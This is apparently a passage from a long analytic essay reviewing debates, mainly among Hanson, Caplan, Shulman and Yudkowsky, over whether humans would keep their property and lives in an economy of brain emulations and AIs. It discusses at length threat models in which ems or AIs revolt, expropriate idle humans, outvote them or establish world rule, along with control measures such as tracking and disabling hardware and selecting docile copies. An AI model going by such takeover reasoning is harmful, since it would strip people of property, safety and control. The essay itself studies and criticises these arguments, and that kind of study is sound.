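Hanson thought the era might last only a year or two in human time. He based this on past growth, in which the world economy doubled seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the em economy also doubled about ten times, about once a month, its era would last about a year. A typical em would experience this as one or two thousand years, somewhat less than the "several millennia" in his book. Hanson did not claim to know what would come next, and he called the predictions fantastic and the evidence for them thin.

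Hanson had a second reason to expect such fast growth. A modern machine shop needs roughly one to three months to make as many machines, of similar quality, as it contains. Today the shop also needs skilled workers, who take decades to grow up, but with ems, factories could produce workers as well as machines.

In a list of ten criticisms on Econlib, Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim." He argued that zoning laws alone might prevent it, and that shortages of natural resources and good locations would also get in the way. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Caplan responded in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Bet On It, that an economy that doubles every month has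 to overcome an accelerating series of obstacles. He put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million even if ems were invented, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would side with him.

Odds of one in a million are hard to defend when growth has already jumped more than once, but Caplan is right that two or three jumps are little evidence of how high the next one would go. Whatever the growth rate, the contract lawyer's pay would fall if copies were cheap and somebody was willing to be copied. A slower em economy would take longer to absorb the copies, so wages would fall more gradually, but humans who lived on investments would also get rich more slowly.

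Alexander doubted that anyone could foresee a society in as much detail as Hanson, who devoted two pages to how ems would swear. Hanson cited the engineer John Watkins, who described the year 2000 in 1900, as evidence that long-range forecasts can succeed. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions, which included strawberries the size of apples, to be even somewhat correct.

Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where his main assumptions held, and in at least 10% of all possible futures. Only a few of his predictions matter much for the position of humans, and those could hold even if he were wrong about details such as swearing.

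### Would ems do as they were told?

Caplan's most damaging objection was to ask why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) expected a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality." He thought most people, and therefore the law, would not regard ems as human, and that at the start humans would decide whose brain to copy and what conditions the copies would live in. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, he added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them.

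Hanson replied that the best evidence about ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are nothing like robots. Fear of pain may motivate people to do routine physical work, but employers who want creativity, initiative or persuasion use other methods. Owners would also gain little from enslaving ems if free ems worked for little more than the cost of their hardware. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems would either have to expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

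Caplan answered with the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. He dismissed most research on motivation because it deals with workers who are free to quit. He argued that slave owners had often punished the wrong people because they didn't know how much each slave could do, and that the owner of a thousand copies of the same em would know much better.

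Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan did so on Econlib and concluded that Hanson was 80% wrong. Hanson went through the same pages in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, and counted disagreements on 12 of 19 claims, or 63%. Six of the twelve depended on Caplan's belief that ems would be docile and robot-like, which the exercise could not test. Without those six, the figure was 31%.

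Hanson has the better evidence on what productive people are like, but his own earlier essay gives Caplan some support, because its lenders look for borrowers with pliable values. A person can be inventive and sociable at work and still be devoted to an employer, and Hanson's replies don't explain why owners wouldn't find a thousand such people.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He accepted most of the book's analysis but thought Hanson had underestimated what employers could do with the tweaks. They could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant only in the part of the brain where it helps, and because an em has no body, there would be no physical side effects. They could also control the part that produces pleasure. If the em's mind wandered, its employer would increase the dose. Alexander saw this as a step towards what the writer Nick Land calls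 an Ascended Economy, in which companies make things for other companies and no longer need humans as workers, investors or customers.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that people who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice problems and opportunities, and that friendship and love help people work together. He argued that evolution kept these habits because they were useful, so adapting them would make more sense than removing them. He thought Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job in psychiatry, was the sort of person an em economy would copy. But he was defending only his picture of the early em era and offered no assurance about what competition might do to ems later.

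### Where this leaves humans

Ems would take nearly all the jobs. Humans could earn wages mainly by serving other humans, and Hanson wrote that those without investments, charity, government support or the ability to steal would probably starve. Caplan agreed with this, though he disputed much else. Hanson's one consolation was that redistributing money from rich humans to poor ones would do little economic harm, if people chose to do it. Taxing income today can discourage people from working, but that problem would mostly disappear once nearly everyone had retired.

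As a group, humans would become extremely rich. They would own everything at the start, and for a while they could own most of the em economy. But Hanson expected them to invest less skilfully than ems, pay less attention and spend more of their income. If the economy doubled every four weeks and human wealth every five, after a year humans would be about 1,350 times as rich as before but own a sixth of the world's wealth. After two years they would own less than 3%. The human population would be about the same size as before, living among billions or perhaps trillions of ems.

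Caplan thought it absurd to call such people marginalized. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would use that word for them, and nobody feels sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars. Hanson said he had used the word because people who heard his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He also questioned how much control shareholders really have over large companies. Human owners of an em firm would have even less, because if they took a day to think over a proposal, the managers would wait nearly three years for an answer.

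Voting would not help humans much either. Hanson thought that giving every em one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might work better. Suppose eight billion humans shared an electorate with a trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed. Humans would have less than 1% of the votes if everyone had one, and about eight in every million if votes were weighted by speed. In Caplan's scenario, humans stay in charge because ems own nothing and do as they are told. If ems can own property and vote, humans probably lose political control within a year or two, even if nobody takes it by force.

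Hanson was least sure about physical safety. He called it "a reasonable hope" that ems would treat humans as people now treat the retired, whom they rarely rob or kill. Humans would also depend on em civilization remaining stable, since a collapse or revolution could kill them along with the retired ems.

The ems would get their values from the roughly one thousand people they were copied from, and from whichever copies did best afterwards. Hanson expected ems to be more religious and more devoted to work than people in rich countries are now, and their society to be less democratic. They would fall in love, make friends and remember human childhoods. They would be grateful to ordinary humans but would not respect them.

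Hanson also compared the arrival of ems with earlier transitions. When humans first appeared, nearly all their close relatives died out, and even the Neanderthals left only a few percent of our DNA. The spread of farming was less one-sided, since many foragers took it up and had children with farmers, and the gains from industry were shared more widely still. Hanson expected ems to reverse this trend. Most humans would gain materially, but the descendants of a tiny fraction of them would dominate the new society.

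## Could humans keep their property and their lives once machines did all the work?

In Hanson's growth model, someone with savings gets richer while their wage collapses, and in *The Age of Em* most humans retire on their investments. Both outcomes depend on humans keeping their savings and investments. *Expropriation* means taking property by force, law or taxation without adequate payment. Human owners in a machine economy would look like easy victims because they would be slow and few, and nobody would need their work. Hanson still thought they might keep what they owned, and he gave much the same reason in 1994, 2009 and 2016.

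### Short people and tall people

In 1994 Hanson asked what would happen if uploads stopped repaying their loans and also seized other people's capital. He pointed out that children could do something similar by refusing to repay their student loans or to pay for their elders' state pensions. He also argued that short people could kill all the tall people but don't, because another group, such as blonds, might be killed next, nobody knows where the killing would end, and some of their best friends are tall.

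Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring countries, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and lend through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or owning them like dogs. In a footnote he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

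The society he described in 2016 doesn't follow this advice very well. Humans would live far from the em cities, and an hour's conversation with a human friend would last six weeks for an em running at typical speed. Ems would remember their human families, but the remaining ties between the two groups would be mostly legal and financial.

### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that law might be enough to protect humans. Some two dozen experts at a recent workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought they had missed the main point. Someone forced to emigrate would look for a country with useful work, cheap goods and safety from thieves, rather than choose one by its people's answers to a survey of values. A pensioner would care less about work but would still want that safety.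 Once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be in the pensioner's position. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if robots dealt with them under the same law that kept the peace among robots.

One reader replied that anyone who could build robots to value obeying the law could presumably give them other values too. Others asked why the robots wouldn't kill everyone. Hanson answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that we could kill our own pensioners or the idle rich, but we don't. He argued that organising the killing would be expensive, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would make it easier to do again, and each plotter would have more reason to fear being next. Victims with friends and business partners everywhere would hear of the plan early, and could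 retaliate or suggest another target. Hanson claimed this only for robots that stayed well integrated and gained power gradually and peacefully.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post about his proposal, begins by arguing that theft is profitable if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what its owner would produce with it. Idle owners produce almost nothing, so their safety depends on the cost of stealing from them.

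People also spare pensioners because they expect to retire themselves, but ems would not expect to become human. Hanson acknowledged this in a passage of the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016), but he thought retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, has revived the argument and applied it to AIs in general. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that owners everywhere would stop trusting their property titles, and would then stop working and investing. He argues that if AIs could earn wages and own property, they would have the same reason to leave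 humans alone.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) objected that Alaskans work and are much like the people who would rob them, whereas AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete, and will then have only its savings. This argument requires AI progress to continue long enough for every AI to expect to become obsolete. Assadi said that if AIs could upgrade themselves instead, perhaps humans could too, though Filan expected AIs to be much easier to upgrade.

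Hanson's ems fit this argument better than most AIs would, because they become obsolete and then live on their savings. A law that let people seize the assets of the idle would frighten every em who hoped to retire. But ems could instead pass a law that applied only to biological humans. They would fear that law only if they believed that a government willing to rob humans would eventually rob retired ems too.

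### A million Alices

Yudkowsky doubted that ems would put up with the arrangement long enough to develop such habits. He said in the comments on Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom* (22 November 2008) that it was not historically realistic to expect them to sit still for more than a week of human time. A typical em would experience that week as 19 years.

Carl Shulman turned this into an argument the next day, in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*. He imagined a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, all experts in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, who knows the new one, offer to work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google will shut them down. The Alices know this, and many other ems expect the same to happen to them.

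Shulman's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Competition fills the economy with the most productive ems and pushes their pay down to near subsistence.
2. Most of the profit from their work goes to the investors who pay for scanning, training and hardware, because investors can choose among many candidates.
3. Better or better-trained copies keep making whole groups of ems unable to pay for their hardware, and creditors then shut those groups down. Most ems expect this to happen to them soon.
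4. Ems in that position will use politics or violence to get capital, unless something reliably stops them.
5. In such a conflict, numbers, ability and weapons often matter more than legal title, and ems would have the numbers and the ability.
6. If nothing reliably stops the ems, they take the owners' wealth.
7. If something does make whole lineages submit to death, one group could use equally obedient ems to rule the world.

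So human owners either lose their wealth to the ems or depend on the goodwill of whoever controls them. Shulman claimed only that world rule would be feasible, and said a singleton built this way need not be unpleasant. It might protect human property, but that protection would depend on its rulers' kindness, which Hanson's argument was not supposed to require.

Shulman had also noticed that ems could ruin human owners by voting to share everything equally, without needing to kill anyone. In Scott Alexander's example, a typical em costs $100 a year to run. An equal share of $200 would double that em's standard of living, but a human would starve on it.

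Caplan assumed that ems would be docile and so would not revolt, and he thought humans would then be "fabulously rich and safe." That assumption removes the risk of revolt but doesn't settle who would give the ems their orders, since docile ems would serve a dictator as readily as a pension fund.

### Hanson's answer to the Alices

Hanson replied on 24 November with *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, denying that his scenario needed unusually obedient ems. He argued that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation alongside great wealth, and the killing of old people who could no longer work. Most of those societies were not totalitarian. In his view, people today find such deaths intolerable because they are rich enough to take that attitude.

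He also suggested precautions. Lenders could track hardware and disable it when payments stopped. They could avoid making too many similar ems obsolete at once in the same place, train each clan for several kinds of work, and choose ems with no history of revolt. They might have to promise ems a slow but permanent retirement. But Hanson added that em societies that had few revolts without such promises would have a substantial competitive advantage.

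Shulman agreed that methods like these could work, and said this was his point: Hanson's scenario relied on powerful means of control. He asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to establish a singleton. He argued that competition between tribes and states had made it impossible in the past to hold back a more efficient way of life everywhere, but that there are fewer independent powers now, and the leading one might be tempted to try. Hanson answered that repossessing bodies, as lenders repossess cars, and checking whether job candidates had been peaceful were nowhere near enough to create a totalitarian world government. He asked for the model behind Shulman's claim. Shulman said he had one, but explaining it would take several more posts.

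Hanson had the better of this exchange on the narrow point, because Shulman did not explain how eviction would lead to world rule. The power to evict tenants does not give a landlord the power to conquer a country. Ems could also fall somewhere between revolting whenever they are in danger and being willing to do anything. They could behave like most bankrupt people, who leave their homes without violence.

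But the reply weakens Hanson's case for the safety of humans. He argued that ems would spare humans by pointing to a society that supports its pensioners, yet his evidence that ems would accept death came from societies that killed their unproductive old people. Most ems would live near subsistence, as people did in those earlier societies, and humans would be like the unproductive old. If competition favours em societies that don't guarantee retirement to their own workers, it is hard to see why it would favour those that are generous to humans.

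### Would governments wait?

Human governments might take the owners' wealth before any em could. Shulman thought an American or Chinese president who understood the consequences of cheap ems would almost certainly nationalise a company about to release them. The shares Hanson wanted people to own would then be among the first assets taken.

James Miller expected a race to begin years before ems were cheap. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, the first em is slow and enormously expensive, but everyone can see that falling computer prices will change that, so governments spend trillions trying to win. The American and Chinese militaries would both prefer that everyone slow down and make sure the ems are friendly, but each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Miller hoped America would have such a large lead that China would not compete and America would not need to rush, but he doubted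 this would happen.

Shulman's concern went beyond the race. A government that abuses or conquers foreigners usually loses what it could have gained by trading with them or taxing them. If their work is worth less than their food, it loses nothing, so self-interest would no longer restrain it, though kindness might. He expected most leaders to begin by disarming other humans and to kill only where they thought it necessary to stop a rival. But he thought states with no material interest in peace would tend to be less peaceful, and he wanted treaties backed by inspections.

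Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants." He said that nuclear weapons are good only for war, while firms and countries would adopt ems for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way of doing things. A week later, in *Total Tech Wars*, he argued that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. A group that thinks its rivals want total victory stops sharing and puts everything into growing and fighting, which gives the rivals reason to do the same. Every big invention makes some people richer than others, so people can treat any big invention as a total war. Hanson conceded that one group might make the final breakthrough when computers were already cheap, become enormously wealthy and, if it believed it was at war, turn that wealth into military power. But he saw nothing special about ems, apart from the size of the change, that made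 total war necessary, and he feared that careless talk of it would help bring it about.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total war" because he had never proposed to hurt anyone. He also thought expectations mattered much less than the technology itself, and he distinguished three possibilities.

| How progress works | If participants keep secrets | If participants share |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
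| Somewhat steeply | One participant's lead compounds until it dominates | Nobody dominates |
| With sudden cliffs | One participant can take over | One participant can still take over after its next discovery |

He said that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only when progress is somewhat steep. He thought nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, probably worked that way, while AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that people can come to see anything as winner-take-all just by expecting others to see it that way, and that he was still waiting for an argument that AI really was.

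Yudkowsky's scheme is useful, but it leaves out wars over prizes that don't exist. Hanson's warning applies to these wars, in which governments can ruin each other in a race that nobody could have won. The warning would not help if there really were cliffs. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do in that case, Hanson said that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and that he might well join Yudkowsky's side.

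### A thousand years in one

Even if em society settled down without a war or a revolt, it would have to stay settled for a very long time. Caplan calculated on Econlib that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%. His figures imply about a hundred generations per human year, each lasting ten em years at typical em speed. If each generation lasted 25 em years instead, there would be forty generations per human year and the chance would be 18%.

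If 1,000 em years pass in each human year, and *p* is the chance of disaster in each em year, then humans get through one of their own years without disaster with probability (1 − *p*)^1000.

| Risk per em year | Risk in one human year | In two human years | In forty human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 18% | 98% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 39% | 63% | almost certain |
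| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% | almost certain |

The last column is roughly what a middle-aged person would care about if the em era lasted that long, though Hanson expected something else to replace that era after a year or two. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 means one disaster every ten thousand years on average, more than twice as long as people have had written laws.

This assumes the same risk in every em year, which is probably too pessimistic. If some em societies are stable and others aren't, those that last for a few centuries will mostly be the stable ones, and the yearly risk will fall. Caplan expected the risk to rise, arguing in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on Bet On It that human-like ems would develop a separate identity and social life within a few of their own generations, and that this could lead to genocide.

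The share of the world's wealth that ems could take by robbing humans would also fall, from nearly all of it on the first day to a sixth after a year at the growth rates in the earlier example. It would be largest at the beginning, when ems still remembered their human families clearly.

Hanson did not dispute the multiplication, but he replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he was. He wrote that offering a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry.

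Hanson and Caplan debated in public in October 2016. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had given a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, and was not sure what he had actually said. That estimate assumes that ems arrive, so it isn't directly comparable with his 2008 figure of below 1% for the sudden rise of a single AI. Hanson's fame as an optimist about AI rests on the 2008 figure, but he allowed up to a 30% chance that the competitive future he thought more likely would kill everyone.

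### Rich minorities and idle owners

In 2008, Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor multitudes immediately exterminating the rich few. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past hundred years had involved expropriating and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. As evidence, he only linked to *World on Fire*, legal scholar Amy Chua's book about countries where a small ethnic minority dominates the economy and democracy gives power to a resentful majority.

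"Most" is probably too strong. The Roma whom the Nazis murdered were poor, and so were the Maya whom the Guatemalan army killed in the 1980s. Shulman also starts from cases where massacres happened. An estimate of how dangerous it is to be a rich minority would also have to count the rich minorities that have lived undisturbed for generations.

Even so, the cases that fit count against Hanson. German Jews were well integrated, with gentile friends, colleagues and relatives, and this did not save them. Uganda's Asians ran much of the country's trade when Idi Amin expelled them in 1972, and the economy suffered badly. Their economic importance did not protect them, so fear of economic damage may not protect people whose work is no longer needed.

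Assadi quotes Martin Niemöller's lines about those who failed to speak out when the Nazis came for others, and takes them as a lesson that AIs would learn. But Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, at first supported Hitler and began to dissent only when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. People who ought to fear being next may not notice until it is too late for the first victims.

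Assadi's main example of the damage expropriation does is Soviet Russia. In 1918 the Bolsheviks began seizing industry and grain under a policy they called War Communism. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A civil war at the time accounts for some of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from people who were using it to produce goods.

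Postwar Japan is a closer parallel to taking property from idle owners. The government bought land from absentee landlords and sold it to their tenants, and inflation soon made the landlords' payments almost worthless. The economy then grew for decades at one of the fastest rates in history. The landlords lost most of their land but kept their lives and their right to vote.

Conquerors have often left local owners in place, and Assadi gives several examples. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols reportedly considered killing the population of northern China and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead. In each case, though, the conquerors needed somebody to govern, collect taxes or work. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands under the British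 and lost them in 1948, a year after the British left. British rule in India lasted about ninety years after 1857, and a society of ems would live through that many years in roughly a month of human time.

The Cherokees had done what Hanson would have advised. They adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they signed treaties. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's government then forced them out. Guive Assadi considers this irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and its wars with them became worse. He may be right, but white Americans kept trusting their own property titles and investing, because they did not expect to be treated like the Cherokees.

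In Assadi's view, the British settlement of Tasmania came closest to a rational total expropriation, where the technological gap was enormous and there was no shared legal system or native government to negotiate with. He concludes that humans are in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly, and safer in a slow, distributed takeoff in which many kinds of AI join mixed organisations. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

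Filan also asked about losses short of extinction. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. Humans could lose much of their wealth and still be richer than before. In the earlier example, they were 1,350 times as rich after a year, so a government that took 90% would leave them 135 times as rich as they began. That wealth would still have to be enough to buy land and food.

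### Who would support people without property?

These arguments concern people who own property. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people who own nothing would do well too. All three work at Mechanize, which aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They note that public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35%. As countries get richer, they spend a larger share on people who find work hardest, such as the old and the disabled. Families also stopped sending children to work once machines had made them rich enough. If full automation multiplied American output and tax revenue by ten, which the three consider conservative, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

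They compare this future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and most welfare benefits go only to citizens. Qataris can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Humans would be like the Qataris, with trillions of machines in place of the migrants.

The comparison is apt. Qataris are rich because migrants can't vote themselves a share and the state can send them home, and the forecast depends on humans keeping similar control over machines. If they do, redistribution could easily be generous, since rich democracies already pay for pensions and would find them much easier to afford. Barnett and colleagues say only that citizens of high-income democracies run little risk of destitution. That gives less reason for hope to people in poor countries, who have no vote in the places where most of the machines would be.

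Barnett and colleagues argue that rich people have little political power, because they would otherwise have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare programmes long ago. But in the future they describe, humans are a tiny, rich elite. If the machines can vote, the same evidence suggests that humans couldn't stop the majority from redistributing their wealth, which is what Shulman was worried about.

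The historical trend also comes from states that needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues had already made this point central to their account of gradual disempowerment. Spending on people who can't work has risen, but those people have usually been the parents, children or future selves of people who could work.

### What each side would have to show

Hanson and Assadi would have to show that machines could not rob humans without frightening one another. They need cases in which taking property from a clearly marked, unproductive group made everyone else feel unsafe, not just evidence that expropriation is often ruinous. The cases of the Cherokees and the Japanese landlords are evidence against their view. They would also need some reason to think that the yearly risk in a fast em society is nearer 1 in 100,000 than 1 in 1,000, and human history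 is too short to distinguish these rates.

Shulman would have to explain why ems could not live as most people do, obeying the law most of the time without obeying every order. He would also have to explain how the power to evict becomes the power to rule, which he has not done, and count the rich minorities that were never attacked along with those that were. Caplan and Mechanize would have to say which humans control the machines and what keeps those humans from cutting off the rest.

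Some of this depends on choices people can still make. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that under present law humans and AIs would each do best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from war. Assadi points out that this assumes AIs will still want to buy human labour, which Hanson's retirees can't offer. Retirees could still hold their savings in the same funds as the machines, under the same courts, so that nobody could easily take the retirees' savings without taking the machines' too. But machines that own property and go to court would be harder to keep in the position of Qatar's migrants, so people would have to choose between the two kinds of protection.

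## Would it be bad if emulated minds or AIs replaced humans as the dominant population?

Suppose the courts keep working, nobody takes the humans' property, and humans enjoy long, rich retirements while ems or AIs run everything else. Hanson has described futures like this for thirty years without calling them catastrophes. He gives different kinds of reasons, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

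### Forecasting and approving

When Yudkowsky pressed Hanson in December 2008, Hanson said he was describing the universe as it was. That is a fair defence of a forecast, since a demographer can predict that a village will empty without being glad about it. But Hanson also argues against efforts to prevent the outcome he predicts, and that argument requires some view of what is good.

Hanson described what he wants from the future in Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after *The Age of Em*. He called the em world a fairly positive picture that other people had taken for a dystopia. He doesn't much mind whether the future shares his cultural values. He wants people to be alive and doing things they value, with lives about as content or meaningful as most humans have had, and he wants civilization to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent. "I just want us to get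 big," he said, and "us" includes ems and AIs. By this standard, the number of lives and how well they go matter, but not whether humans live them.

Hanson does worry about some changes in values, though. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilizations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. In the autumn of 2026, he blogged repeatedly about "cultural drift", including in a post titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. He worries about cultures that change without learning from the results. He counts on competition to correct them, whereas Yudkowsky feared that competition would destroy everything worth having.

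### What earlier peoples would have thought

Hanson often points out that farmers displaced foragers and industrial societies displaced farmers. He expects AI to continue this pattern and advises people in the old world to join the new one as best they can.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 blog post, Hanson argued that our descendants would be strange even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, an 80-year life would span 4,000 years' worth of cultural change. He thought most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, and he credited progress partly to widespread ignorance of the future.

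In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several conversations in which Hanson tried this argument on people who fear AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked what an ancient person would dislike about the modern world. Hanson answered that we have abandoned our ancestors' gods, talk back to our elders, put romance before duty to the family, and command and destroy nature. Mowshowitz thought that an ancient Greek or Egyptian, after getting over the shock, would see much good in our world and adopt most of its attitudes, including its rejection of slavery. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributed this tolerance to something biological humans have in common, which AIs might lack.

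Hanson's history shows that initial disgust is poor evidence against a change, but it can't show that the change was good, because the people who now approve of it grew up with its results. If slavery had spread everywhere instead of becoming illegal, people raised in that world might approve of it too. Mowshowitz's test of what the ancestors would think after reflection is better, but nobody can carry it out.

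### Ems and AIs as descendants

It is easy to see why Hanson counts ems as descendants of humanity, since they remember a human childhood. AIs trained from scratch are a harder case, but Hanson argued in his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that they are also "literally our descendants."

Hanson defined genes as whatever parts of a person shape the behaviour of that person and of those who come after. He argued that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AIs to fit into human society, so they give them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, a taste for art and respect for law. Those AIs will help build later ones and pass these tendencies on. Since natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, including very different ones, he concluded that an instinct to fight AIs is an evolutionary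 mistake.

Hanson compared AI to settling space. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth because settlers would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might even kill them. Hanson replied that nobody lives in space yet and all the possible settlers are descendants of people on Earth, so Earth's people have no rival group to fear. He thinks AIs will similarly extend civilization into a larger space of possible minds.

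In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after more than a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk, Hanson suggested that people disagree about AI mainly because some feel much more loyalty to humans as a group than others do. Those who feel it strongly also tend to value whatever AIs experience less, and to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together. Hanson compared this with how people who favour their own race or nation think about foreigners. He made the point again in *Don't Other AIs*, a post published on 25 September 2026.

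Hanson's comparison with prejudice is inconclusive, because the beliefs he listed would also go together if people had first concluded that AIs were likely to be dangerous and then become wary of them. He acknowledged that causes could run in both directions. His appeal to evolution is also weak, because people don't usually take their morals from natural selection. For example, couples who use contraception aren't making a moral mistake, even though they have fewer descendants.

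The space analogy also works only for a limited time. Hanson accepted that once people live both on Earth and in space, it might make sense for each side to favour its own. If so, the same would apply to humans and AIs once there are AIs with interests of their own.

Most ems would be copies of about a thousand people, so nearly everyone alive today would be at best distantly related to them. Oddly, under Hanson's wide definition of a gene, an AI trained on the writing of millions of people would inherit something from far more people than ems would, though much less from each. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who want posthumans to replace our species still reject handing the world to AIs. They want the posthumans to be transformed humans. Copied brains would satisfy them, but Hanson's mind children might not.

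### Would anyone be worse off?

The example of the contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay suggests a defence of replacement that doesn't depend on ancestry. Everyone in her deal gains, since the copy would rather exist than not and humans who own shares in the lender get richer. It is hard to object to a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a *Pareto improvement*.

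But a human lawyer with no savings does have a complaint, because she loses her $100,000 salary. The winners gain enough to compensate her, but the change is a Pareto improvement only if they actually compensate the losers.

The happiness of millions of copies can't make up for her loss under the Pareto test, which doesn't allow one person's gain to cancel another's loss. Counting the copies as winners is also a problem, because someone who doesn't exist yet can't be party to a deal, and if the deal falls through, nobody has missed out. Only people who exist either way have positions that can be compared before and after.

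An em has a better claim than a human child to have consented to being created, because she remembers agreeing to the copying as if she had done it herself. But she also inherited the loan and the risk of eviction, while the original kept the house and the husband. Her memory of agreeing is some evidence that the bargain was fair, but weaker evidence if lenders chose her for her pliable values.

If we leave out the copies, the defence depends on whether present-day humans keep their property and whether the rich support the poor. To include the copies, Hanson needs a different principle, that it is good to create lives worth living. Many people accept this to some degree, but it has well-known difficulties. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that simply adding up welfare can rank a huge population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose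 lives are excellent, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion.

The market for copies could lead to something like Parfit's huge population. Ben, in the earlier example, keeps copying himself until every Ben is left with exactly $15,000 a year, the least that makes life worth living for him. At that income, no Ben gains anything by being alive, so even a billion of them add almost nothing to total wellbeing.

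Selection would change this result. Suppose Cara finds life worthwhile on $5,000 but can't work well on less than $8,000. Competition wouldn't push her income below $8,000, because the lost output would outweigh the saving, so every Cara would have $3,000 more than she needed to find life worthwhile. Ems might well be glad to exist, as Hanson supposed, but largely because the market had selected people who are easily satisfied. That could be good news about the ems or a sign that their satisfaction has become a poor measure of how well they live.

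Human losses can also look small next to large populations of future minds. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. The Pareto argument would rule out this trade because it leaves humans worse off, but Hanson's preference for a bigger civilization would not rule it out on its own.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted a singleton

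Yudkowsky took the opposing view in *Singletons Rule OK* on 30 November 2008. He found Hanson's dislike of winner-take-all outcomes puzzling, because to him "the non-singleton future is the one that is obviously abhorrent."

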